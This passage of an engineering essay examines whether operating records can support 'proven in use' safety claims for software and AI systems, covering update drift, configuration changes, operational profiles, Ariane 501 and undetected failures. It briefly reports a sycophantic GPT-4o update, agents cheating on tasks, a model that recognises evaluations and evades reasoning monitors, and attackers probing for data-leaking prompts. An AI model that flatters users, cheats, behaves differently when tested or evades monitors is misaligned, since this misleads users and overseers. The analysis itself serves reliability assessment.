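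If dangerous tasks make up a share s of the traffic and the assistant fails on them with probability q, the probability of a dangerous failure per task is s × q. To support a claim about q at 95% confidence, the operator needs

n ≈ 3.0 / (s × q)

tasks in total. With s and q both at 1 in 10,000, that is 300 million tasks, or 300 days at a million a day. By then the operator will probably have replaced the model, in which case much of the record belongs to an older version.

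Salako and Muhammad's monitor has the same problem. In their worked example, the monitor fails to intervene when it should on two of the 50,000 logged calls. With two failures, the chi-squared formula gives a multiplier of 6.3, so the 95% bound is about 1 missed intervention in 8,000 calls. But the planned manoeuvre is presumably safe on most calls, and the monitor only has to allow it. If 500 of the calls required an intervention, the bound for those calls is about 1 in 80, which is the more relevant figure when a car is about to hit something.

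Their 50,000 calls also come from one narrow set of conditions, which they call an operational slice. Their example is daytime driving in a dry city, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one software version. In their sample log, a car leaves the slice when it speeds up from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second and returns when it slows down. An operator needs to count calls separately for each slice it wants to make a claim about. A fleet with a hundred million calls may therefore have plenty of evidence about ordinary traffic and almost none about a junction at night in snow.

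Annex D gives an early example of this discounting. A program has run at least 7.5 million times at several installations over several years, but its users estimate that only one run in a hundred meets the statistical conditions, so they count 75,000. The IEC then assumes that 4,000 different tests would cover everything the program does, and calculates a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that the 75,000 runs missed any of them. No number of tests could cover everything a language model does, but its operator can still discount its total number of runs in the same way.

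To do this, the operator has to decide which tasks are dangerous before seeing how they turned out. Otherwise the operator may call a task dangerous only after it has gone wrong, or leave out a failure because the task looked harmless. Sorting the tasks can be difficult. A request to tidy up a folder is dangerous if the folder contains the only copy of a hospital's records, but a classifier that sorts requests by their wording would group it with harmless tasks such as emails.

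## Keeping the item unchanged while the record accumulates

If an operator needs 300 days of tasks to support a claim, the same system must perform all of them, because a record is evidence only about the configuration that produced it. In the urn model, any change to the program may turn some white balls black, and the old record cannot show which ones.

### Why the count starts again

Most of the standards call for version records and an analysis of each change, but a change does not automatically end a claim. Schäbe and Braband are stricter, and think people should usually treat a component as a different one after a bug fix, with its operating hours starting again from zero. Their mathematics requires the process that triggers faults to stay steady over time, and changing the software breaks that assumption even if the change is an improvement.

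Suppose a plant has 500 transmitters, which together run for about 4.4 million hours a year. A SIL 2 claim at the upper end of the band requires 3 million failure-free hours, or about eight months of operation. If the manufacturer releases new firmware every six months and the plant installs it, each version accumulates only about 2.2 million hours, so the plant can never make the claim, even after ten years without a failure. The strict view also penalises good maintenance, since a manufacturer loses its record by correcting a harmless display error. It is still the safer default, because a small edit can introduce a serious fault that was not present during the earlier hours.

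### Reusing the history of unchanged modules

The usual reply is that most of the program did not change. Ladkin works through this reply with his imaginary temperature sensor, whose logging code fails. The repair turns version 1.4 into version 1.5, which has no record. But the logger is separate from the code that processes the temperature readings, so version 1.5 consists of the old processing code and a new logger. The maker's impact analysis finds no harmful interaction between them.

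This gets the sensor back on sale, but the old operating hours contribute little. The maker persuades the assessors with its original specifications, the impact analysis and some formal verification of the processing code, then counts the hours for version 1.5 from zero. In the 61508 Association's example of combined routes, by contrast, the old release's record still counts.

Either way, somebody has to show that the new part cannot disturb the old one, for example by overwriting its memory or taking too much processor time. Engineers can do this for well-structured code because each module has defined inputs and outputs, and they can trace which parts of the program read or write a given piece of data.

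### Why neural networks are harder to divide

A trained network has no comparable boundaries. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights together, and a large share of them contribute to every answer. A developer who retrains a language model to handle dates better cannot point to a part of it that still does everything else exactly as before. Freezing the original weights and training a small add-on does not solve this, because the add-on influences later answers on every subject. Developers can measure how much behaviour changed on a set of test questions, but they have no accepted analysis to show that retraining affected only the behaviour they meant to change.

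Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates within families of small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but the new versions failed some questions that their predecessors had answered correctly. For example, one model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

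A team could perhaps keep the record for the old model's more confident answers if an update changed only the least confident ones. Sheng and Lu compared answers that an update broke with answers that survived it, and measured how often the old model had been less confident in the broken one. Guessing would give 50%, and the result was 74% to 84% on a multiple-choice test, depending on the update, and 44% to 64% on the programming problems. None of the other warning signs they tried worked for every task and update.

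Updates to commercial models have similar effects. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the instructions fixed and had successive models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of the grades from right to wrong, and the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini did so for 28%. (The paper describes the 28% as a share of the older model's correct grades. But accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on the other, so the newer model must have lost at least 35% of those. The figure makes sense only as a share of all grades.)

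With a different set of instructions, the same GPT update raised accuracy on the first dataset from 39% to 45%. The effect of new weights therefore depends on the rest of the configuration, so an operator cannot rely on another company's good experience with an update. A wrong relevance grade is not dangerous, and the older models also made many mistakes. But if a safety claim allowed 1 failure in 1,000, an update that caused failures in 2.3% of cases would produce 23 times the allowed number.

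A team can at least find out where two versions differ. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes a simple measure of drift:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome a version produces for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. Somebody should inspect any request for which the outcome type changes, though the change is not necessarily bad. The measure misses cases in which both versions answer and only the new answer is wrong. Even if the outcome type doesn't change for any of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the 95% upper bound on D is still about 3 in 1,000.

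### What an AI system's configuration includes

The weights are only one of the things that an operator would have to hold fixed:

- The model weights, including any add-on weights.
- The system instructions, which are the standing text that a company puts before each user's request.
- The tools the model can call, with their versions and permissions.
- The retrieval sources, meaning the documents or databases the system searches before it answers.
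- The sampling settings, such as how much randomness goes into each word, and the setting for how long the model reasons.
- The safety filters that block requests or send them to another model.
- The serving software and hardware, which run the model and decide how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

Many products contain several of these sets. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, describes applications that process a single query in separate steps for checking safety, classifying the user's intent, rewriting, answering and formatting. Each step has its own instructions, and the guide recommends revalidating all of them when the model changes.

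Retrieved content is especially hard to keep unchanged. A company can freeze its own collection of manuals, though users will then get outdated ones. It cannot freeze the web, so the operator of an agent that searches the web has to treat the pages as part of the environment and show that future pages will resemble past ones.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

An operator may not know that the configuration has changed, because the model's name can stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to it in ChatGPT over the following year. The update of 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

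OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tests and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This is a direct problem for the modular argument, because testing the changes separately did not reveal their combined effect.

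A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. Some requests went to the wrong servers, a configuration error corrupted some outputs, and a compiler bug interfered with how the system chose the next word. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during the worst hour, on 31 August.

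According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that fault began on 5 August, and the company opened an investigation about four weeks later. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on three kinds of hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. A customer who kept a careful log under the name "Claude Sonnet 4" would have unknowingly mixed results from healthy and faulty configurations.

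Three more changes, none of them to the model's weights, affected Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (weights) | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | About 4 days |
| Sonnet 4 routing fault (serving software) | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
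| Sonnet 4 output corruption (server configuration) | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Code reasoning effort lowered from high to medium (setting) | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning (conversation handling) | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code limit on answer length (system instructions) | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

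Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately and told users, so the 34 days were not a failure to detect the change. The other two changes got past extensive checks. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the limit on answer length. One test showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed instructions one at a time.

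People outside the provider have even less evidence of whether a model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, and suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. That is possible, but a model that chooses words partly at random can also fail by chance, and a single failure is not enough to tell which happened.

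### How long a version stays in service

Google released Gemini Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 within three and a half months between May and September 2026, according to Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab. That is about one every five weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. In five weeks, 10,000 copies running continuously accumulate 8.4 million hours, well short of the 30 million hours that Annex D gives for SIL 2.

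A new release does not immediately remove the old one, though. *AI Assurance* says providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general availability. The 10,000 copies reach 30 million hours in 125 days, which would leave at most 8 to 14 months to use the claim. A hospital with ten copies would collect only about 130,000 hours in 18 months, less than half of the 300,000 it needs even at the upper end of the SIL 1 band. It could combine its hours with other hospitals' only if they all used the same instructions, tools and settings.

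The software around a model changes much faster than the model. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 to 2.1.116 on 20 April. The three changes in the table and their reversals alone created six new configurations in under seven weeks, with at most 22 days between them. If each new configuration restarts the count, 10,000 copies accumulate at most 5.3 million hours between restarts.

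### Ways to hold a system still

One remedy is to pin the model by asking the provider for a fixed version. This preserves the weights, and a customer who writes its own instructions and tools can freeze those as well. The Claude Code changes of 2026 did not affect customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API, but the serving faults of 2025 did, so pinning does not protect a record against changes in the provider's infrastructure. Pinning also works only until the provider retires the version.

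An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep everything unchanged for as long as it likes, but known faults then stay in place and the model falls behind newer ones. Security is a harder problem, because installing a patch changes the configuration and not installing it leaves a known weakness open to attackers.

A frozen narrow model, such as the network in a flame detector, makes this easier. It does one job, needs no outside service and can stay the same for years, so its operating record can grow much as a transmitter's does, but the maker gives up improving it from experience. US medical regulation developed around products like this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely unchanged, and generally requires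 a new submission for changes.

The FDA can now also approve a plan for future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that the manufacturer describe each planned change, explain how it will develop and test the change, and assess the benefits and risks. The plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data from the same patient population or accepting images from another make of scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

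The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a retrained version meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. Releasing a version that fails them would deviate from the plan, and the FDA can take legal action. The guidance also limits gradual drift. When a manufacturer justifies a new device by its similarity to one with such a plan, it must generally compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

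Such a plan preserves the permission to sell the device, but each new version must qualify through fresh tests, without credit for the hours patients spent with the old one. A similar plan could still help with a proven-in-use claim by specifying in advance which changes restart the count of operating hours. It would suit a classifier that a team can retest on a few thousand labelled scans. For a general-purpose model, the manufacturer would have to define acceptance criteria for everything people might ask it to do.

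Few manufacturers have used the option so far. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. This is probably partly because the final guidance came out only in December 2024, but the researchers think there are also other, unidentified barriers.

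## Matching past and intended operating environments

An unchanged component can fail more often in a new plant if conditions there trigger its existing faults more often.

### Why a failure rate depends on the use

Suppose the controller in the vessel trip mishandles any pressure rise faster than 5 bar per second. In a plant where 1 demand in 10,000 involves such a rise, it fails on 1 demand in 10,000. If the same controller is installed in a plant with a larger pump, where 1 demand in 20 involves such a rise, it fails on 1 in 20. The failure rate therefore depends on both the controller and its operational profile, which is how often different inputs and conditions occur in use.

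Ladkin and Littlewood build this into their definition of the probability of failure. It is the chance that the software gives a wrong output when someone draws an input at random according to the frequencies in use:

P(failure) = Σ P(d) × F(d)

The sum runs over every possible input d. P(d) is how often the input occurs, and F(d) is 1 if the software fails on that input and 0 otherwise. Moving the software to a new environment changes only the values of P(d), but that can change the total by any amount. The inputs also include bad data from faults elsewhere in the system, so a plant with worn sensors has a different profile from one with new sensors, even if both make the same product.

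### Similar or identical

IEC 61508 accepts a record of past operation if the conditions were close enough to the intended ones. According to Ladkin, the 2010 edition's wording for software is "sufficiently similar". He and Littlewood say the past and future distributions of inputs must be identical, and they use the example of a hidden maintenance mode to explain why.

Some critical software has a debug mode that lets maintenance staff inspect its internal data. In this mode, the software routinely fails to do its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the developers know the combination but the buyer may not. The supplier's operating history leaves out time spent in debug mode, since nobody would think it relevant to normal use.

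Suppose a controller of this kind has met 30,000 demands without a failure, which supports a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand at 95% confidence. In the buyer's plant, 1 demand in 200 contains the combination that switches on debug mode, and the other 199 match the record. The controller therefore fails on 1 demand in 200, which is 50 times the limit. A longer record would not have helped, because three million demands without that combination would support a limit of 1 in a million and the controller would still fail just as often.

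Schäbe and Braband ask only that the recorded environment be representative, meaning typical for the component and including the changes that normally occur there. In their model, the inputs in two plants may differ as long as they trigger failures in the same pattern. This is mathematically correct, because only the inputs that cause failures matter. But to apply this condition, a team would have to know which inputs those are, and if it knew, it would fix the faults.

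Patrick Graydon, a researcher at Mälardalen University in Sweden, raised a related problem in a mailing-list discussion that Ladkin had started in 2013. He described proven in use as an argument by analogy, in which software that worked in one situation is expected to work in another like it. The argument holds only if people have the right definition of "like". If they did, they could drop the analogy and show directly that the new situation meets the conditions under which the software works. Graydon doubted that anyone knows those conditions for many software systems.

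Taken literally, the requirement for identical distributions would rule out nearly every claim, because no two plants are identical and conditions at a single plant change from year to year. It makes more sense as a default that counts every difference against the claim until someone shows it is harmless. The IEC's rule on Omron's page, that any difference requires analysis and testing, comes close to this. The risk is that an assessor will judge two environments similar and skip that work.

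### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about half a minute after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4.

Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 both used an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer that works out which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

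The part of the software that failed had no purpose in flight. It aligned the unit before launch, but a requirement from earlier Ariane models kept it running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this feature let engineers restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The Board presumed that the project kept it because people thought it unwise to change software that worked. Leaving an item unchanged protects its record, but here it brought an unnecessary function into an environment it was not designed for.

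During alignment, the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might exceed such a limit, but they protected only four because the computer was not supposed to use more than 80% of its capacity. They left this one and two others unprotected, reasoning that all three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

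The Board confirmed that the number could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's flight path while the alignment software was running. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large and the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. To correct a deviation that had not happened, the main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply and air pressure tore it apart.

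Several tests could have revealed the problem. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992, the project decided to use simulated units in its full flight simulations, partly because it considered the real ones already qualified. The Board accepted the reasons for this as technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure.

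Schäbe and Braband treat the case as a failed proven-in-use argument. They also point out that Ariane 4's 116 flights in total, at roughly an hour each, fall far short of what any SIL requires. But more flights would not have helped. Even a million Ariane 4 launches would have produced no value above the limit, and the record would still have been accurate about how the software behaved on Ariane 4.

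### The temperature sensor that failed every two weeks

Ladkin's imaginary temperature sensor, discussed earlier, ran into trouble because of a much less obvious change. The 100 sensors in the field had run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. They worked in air at about 100°C and 95% humidity. When something went wrong at a plant, the temperature could rise to 500°C for some hours, with caustic substances in the air. Staff then shut the plant down, inspected the sensor and restarted everything.

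The new plant reached these extreme conditions for a few hours every day. Ladkin stresses that this was within the sensor's specification, so the assessor in his story accepted the two environments as similar enough.

The sensor's hardware had also changed slightly. A chip manufacturer had discontinued some supporting chips, so the sensor's maker switched to their replacements. The sensor's maker had thorough evidence that the new chips would carry out the old instructions exactly as the old ones had. However, heat and humidity made the new chips report errors somewhat more often, and sometimes four did so at once.

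The software could handle four simultaneous errors twice, but on the third occasion it ran out of space to log them and crashed. In the old plants, extreme conditions always led to a shutdown, and the restart cleared the log before it could fill up. The new plant kept running, so the log kept filling. (A crash in the logging code also raises the question of whether the sensor would have recorded its own failure.)

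The sensor now failed dangerously about once every two weeks, or every 336 hours. Its SIL 1 target allowed one such failure in 100,000 hours, so it was failing about 300 times too often. The example is somewhat contrived, since it needs a new environment and new chips at the same time. But both changes affect the software in the same way, because an error report from a chip is an input like any other. The example shows that a team can't establish a match by checking that every input stays within its specified range. Each condition in the new plant had occurred in the old ones, but the conditions now occurred more often and without a restart in between.

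### The software that depended on GPS

A careful engineer could at least have listed the relevant differences in advance for Ariane and the sensor. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a real assessment in which that would have been difficult. The developer of some moderately critical software assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. None of its functions needed location data, it used no outside code known to rely on GPS, and the developer had explicitly tried to avoid any dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

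Ladkin and Littlewood do not say what the connection was. GPS also supplies accurate time, so other equipment may have been using it to set a clock. An operating history for this software would probably not have mentioned GPS, because the signal was always there and nobody thought it mattered. A buyer who matched every recorded condition could still have installed the software somewhere with no GPS reception.

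Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require very high assurance that no unnoticed condition of this kind has influenced the record. They don't offer a general method for getting it. The jammer worked because the assessors chose to test a claim the developer had made in good faith, but they first had to think of GPS.

### Analysing the differences and testing them

When a team knows that the profile will change, it begins with an impact analysis, in which it lists the differences and works out how each could affect the software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's recommendations describe the work involved, which is to identify every assumption the code makes about the values it receives, check the range of every variable, state all restrictions on the equipment's use, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests. For the number that overflowed, the analysis would have meant comparing its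 largest value on the new flight path with 32,767.

The team then tests the software under the new conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how many extra tests this takes. Their method is meant for systems such as reactor protection, where engineers can sort demands into classes according to what has gone wrong in the plant. For n failure-free tests of each class, the 95% bound on the overall failure probability is approximately

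3.0 × the largest value of p / n

where p is the share of demands that will belong to that class in the intended use. If the tests have the same profile as the intended use, p / n is the same for every class, and the formula reduces to the usual 3.0 divided by the total number of tests.

In one example, a system has passed all 3,000 of its tests, which fall into five classes. This supports a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class, but in actual use that class might make up 10.2% of demands. Six successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 39% for that class, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. The bound on the overall failure probability would then be about 1 in 25, which is 40 times weaker than before.

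The team can reverse most of this increase in the bound with a few hundred extra tests. With 300 extra tests of the rare class, the bound is at worst about 1 in 450, whichever class grows by ten percentage points. With 300 extra tests of every class, or 1,500 in all, the bound returns to 1 in 1,000 whichever class grows.

The team needs many more tests if it knows nothing about the future profile. It then has to test each class as if every demand might belong to it, which takes 3,000 tests per class, or 15,000 for five classes. The method also assumes that the list of classes is complete and that the tests within each class are typical of it. Neither assumption would have held for the software that turned out to need GPS.

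### Bishop's rescaling method

An operator who cannot sort demands into classes but has access to the code can measure how often each segment of the program runs under the old and new profiles, as Bishop (2002) proposed in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. Faults in a segment that rarely ran in the past have had little chance to appear, so that segment deserves the most suspicion if it runs often under the new profile.

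Bishop starts from an earlier result about a program whose developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault has a probability λ of causing a failure in each test, the chance that it survives T tests and then causes a failure in the next one is

λ(1 − λ)ᵀ

This probability is small if λ is large, because the developers will already have found the fault, and also if λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. It is highest at λ = 1/(T + 1), where it is less than 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. For N faults, the chance of failure in the next test is therefore below N/(eT). With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, that bound is about 1 in 2,300.

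Bishop adapts this bound to a new profile by multiplying it by a scale factor. For each segment of the program, he divides how often it runs under the new profile by how often it ran under the old one. The scale factor is the average of these ratios, with longer segments given more weight.

For example, a program might have a main segment and two branches, each ten lines long. In testing, 99% of runs took the left branch and 1% took the right, but in the new use the split is even. The ratio of the new execution rate to the rate in testing is 1 for the main segment, about 0.5 for the left branch and 50 for the right. The average is about 17, so the bound on the failure probability becomes about 17 times weaker. If the tests had been split evenly, the factor would have been 1 for any later split. Bishop calls such tests "fair", and thinks perfect fairness is probably unachievable in real programs,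 mainly because of loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on one another.

He tried the method on a reactor-trip program with 12 known faults, using three ways of generating inputs.

| Inputs in testing | Inputs in later use | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly central values | Mostly extreme values | 346 |
| Mostly central values | All values equally likely | 115 |
| Mostly extreme values | Mostly central values | 6.2 |
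| All values equally likely | Mostly extreme values | 1.2 |

The asymmetry arises because much of the program checks for values near the edge of the allowed range, and ordinary inputs seldom reach that code. A record of smooth operation is therefore little help in predicting how the program will behave under difficult conditions, whereas a record of varied or difficult operation transfers fairly well to other environments. In the experiments Bishop plotted, the failure rates stayed within the rescaled bounds, and a European Space Agency antenna-design program with 28 known faults gave similar results.

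The method depends on four further assumptions: each fault sits in a single segment, a faulty segment causes failures in proportion to how often it runs, every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and the execution counts capture everything relevant about the profile. Bishop argues that violating the first three often has little effect or makes the result conservative, though he wants more evidence.

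The fourth assumption is the most serious weakness. A segment can run as often as before but receive more of the values that make it fail, and Bishop acknowledges that his theory excludes this case. This happened on Ariane 5, where the faulty conversion would have run about as often as on Ariane 4, so counting executions would not have revealed the problem. Rescaling is useful for finding neglected code, but it cannot replace an analysis of the values that reach the code.

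### Open environments and AI systems

Rescaling is even less useful for a neural network. An ordinary network performs nearly the same calculation for every input, so its execution counts barely change and the scale factor stays near 1 no matter how unfamiliar the inputs are. The method based on classes of demand works without access to the program, but it requires a complete list of classes, which nobody can write for a general-purpose language model.

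A system's past record becomes weaker evidence of safety as new uses make up more of its tasks. Wohlin notes in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* that usage changes when developers add services or users behave differently. Suppose an assistant has completed 30,000 tasks without a dangerous failure, which supports an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its dangerous failure rate. Users then discover that it can interpret blood tests, which soon make up 1% of its tasks. The record contains no blood tests, so it can't rule out that the assistant gets all of them dangerously wrong, and the overall bound rises to about 1 in 100.

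An operator who argues that interpreting blood tests resembles other medical tasks in the record would need to know which resemblances affect the model's behavior, which is Graydon's problem again. The share of requests to a language model that count as new can range from almost none to almost all, depending on how broadly one groups them.

Attackers change the profile on purpose, so a record of ordinary use provides no bound on the failures they are trying to cause. In the urn model, they search the urn for black balls instead of drawing at random. Suppose one request in a billion makes an assistant reveal private data. A service that handles a million requests a day would reveal data about once every three years, until somebody published the wording. After that it might happen a thousand times in an afternoon. Ladkin and Littlewood make the same point about debug mode, noting that an insider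 who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually.

Greater autonomy also changes the situations an agent meets. If users approve each action, the record reflects the agent and its users together, and it omits what would have followed from the actions they refused. Suppose an agent mistakenly proposes to delete a configuration file that is still in use. Without a user to refuse, it would delete the file and then have to work on a broken system, a situation that may never have occurred in the supervised record. Claude Code users approved fewer actions by hand as they gained experience, so the situations in the profile can change even if the tasks stay the same.

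A change of setting can have large effects on an AI system's behaviour. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, a single accepted cheat in a shared file more than doubled the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. How far a record of past operation applies to a new setting therefore depends on the model as well as on the change. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update did well in tests and a small trial but was sycophantic in use.

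### Models that recognise tests

Engineers can add simulated demands to a reactor protection system's record because the system receives the same kind of signals in a test as in an emergency. The simulation only has to reproduce those signals accurately. The system at Sizewell B went through 5,000 simulated demands to support its limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, according to Bishop and Povyakalo.

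A language model may notice clues that a situation is artificial, such as an unusually neat problem or a company that does not exist. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

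Such clues are part of the input, so they can affect behaviour much as the hidden combination switches on debug mode. A test suite might match real use in subject, difficulty and length but still contain clues that make the model more careful. Even a million successes would then support only a claim about how the model behaves when it can recognise a test.

A model that recognises a test might still be as careful in real use as it is in the test. An operator who wants to count test results towards an operating history has to show that it is, for example by comparing results on tests the model recognises with results on realistic tests it does not. Records from real use avoid this problem, but they contain far fewer of the rare and dangerous situations that tests are designed to create.

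### Narrow models with bounded inputs

The most promising candidate is a narrow model whose inputs people can list, limit and monitor. Suppose the flame detector with the small frozen network receives only a few measurements, such as the brightness and flicker of infrared light. Its maker can define the permitted range of each measurement and sort the situations the detector meets into classes, such as sunlight, hot machinery and welding. A simple program outside the network can check every input and switch to a conventional detector if a measurement leaves its range.

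Suppose the detector has judged 12,000 independent situations correctly, 300 of them with welding nearby. This supports an error probability below 1 in 4,000. At a new site, welding will make up 10% of situations instead of 2.5%. Under Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the bound weakens by a factor of four, to 1 in 1,000, and 900 more successful tests with welding would restore it to 1 in 4,000. The calculation requires knowing the classes of situation and how often each occurs, so nobody could do it for a chatbot.

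The monitor has to record how often each class occurs and in what order, because range checks alone are not enough, as Ladkin's sensor showed. Somebody also has to compare the results with the original record. Bishop likewise recommends monitoring the profile during operation and adjusting the bound when the profile changes. If the site doubles its welding, the operator can then withdraw or recalculate the claim before the detector misses a fire.

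Input bounds become harder to define as the number of inputs grows. With three measurements, a team can test most of the combinations that matter. A camera image has millions of pixels, and each can be within its normal range even when the whole image shows something the network has never processed. For a camera, the monitor would have to detect whether a scene is familiar, which would probably require another learned model. Engineers would then have to justify that model's operating history too. A detector with a few simple sensors avoids this problem, but conventional software could often do the same job.

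## Detecting and reporting every failure

A detector's record can be misleading even if the detector and its environment never change, because the record contains only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down.

### Failures that happen and failures that people record

The formulas for failure-free use refer to all failures that happened, including any that nobody noticed. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require perfect detection, which means that every failure was observed and recorded and no success was mistaken for a failure. In the urn model, an unnoticed failure is a black ball mistaken for a white one.

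Suppose the software fails dangerously with probability p on each demand, and staff notice each of these failures with probability d. Each demand then adds a failure to the log with probability d × p, so the chance that n demands leave a clean log is

(1 − dp)ⁿ ≈ e^(−dpn)

Setting this equal to 1 − C, as in the zero-failure formula, gives the upper bound on p:

p ≈ −ln(1 − C) / (d × n)

If staff notice a fraction d of dangerous failures, n demands with a clean log count as only about d × n failure-free demands. When d is 10%, 3,000 demands count as 300, and the 95% upper bound on the dangerous failure rate is 1 in 100 demands instead of 1 in 1,000. When d is 0.1%, they count as three, and the clean log is compatible with software that fails every time.

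The correction uses a single value of d for all failures, which can mislead if some kinds are detected less often than others. Suppose some failures crash the controller, which staff always notice, while others produce a slightly wrong output that nobody notices. A clean log of 3,000 demands then bounds the crash rate at 1 in 1,000 but puts no bound on the rate of wrong outputs. An engineer who assumed the two kinds were equally common would set d at 50% and calculate a bound of 1 in 500, but the log contains no evidence for that assumption.

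### Estimating the detection rate

A log with no recorded failures can't be used to estimate d, the share of failures that staff catch. One way to estimate it is to plant known failures and count how many staff catch. If they catch all 30 planted failures, the zero-failure formula puts the share they miss below about 10% at 95% confidence, so d is above about 90%. The final claim then relies on two estimates, each at 95% confidence, and the confidence that both are right may be as low as 90%. The planted failures must also resemble real ones, which is difficult because a team is unlikely to plant kinds of failure it has never thought of, and staff probably miss those most often.

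If the record contains some failures, a team can estimate d by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose the operators logged 20 failures, and a separate review of instrument recordings found 15, of which 10 were already in the log. The log caught 10 of the 15 failures in the review, so d for the log is about 67% and the true total is about 30. This works only if the two methods miss failures independently. If both overlook the same subtle errors, the estimate of d will be too high.

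### How failures go missing in industry

Suppose the pressure trip fails on a demand and the relief valve opens. The pressure falls, nobody is hurt, and an operator notes in the shift log that the relief valve opened. Unless somebody asks why the inlet valve was still open, the trip's failure goes unrecorded. Analog Devices lists this masking of failures by redundancy among the problems with relying on proven in use.

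Masking can also happen during data analysis. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a program that prepares sensor readings and passes them to a second program. An analyst evaluating the second program might discard every run in which the first failed. Some of those runs may also contain failures of the second program, and those have to count. The analyst can keep such runs if they can reconstruct the inputs the second program received, though its inputs may then have a different distribution from the one in the claim.

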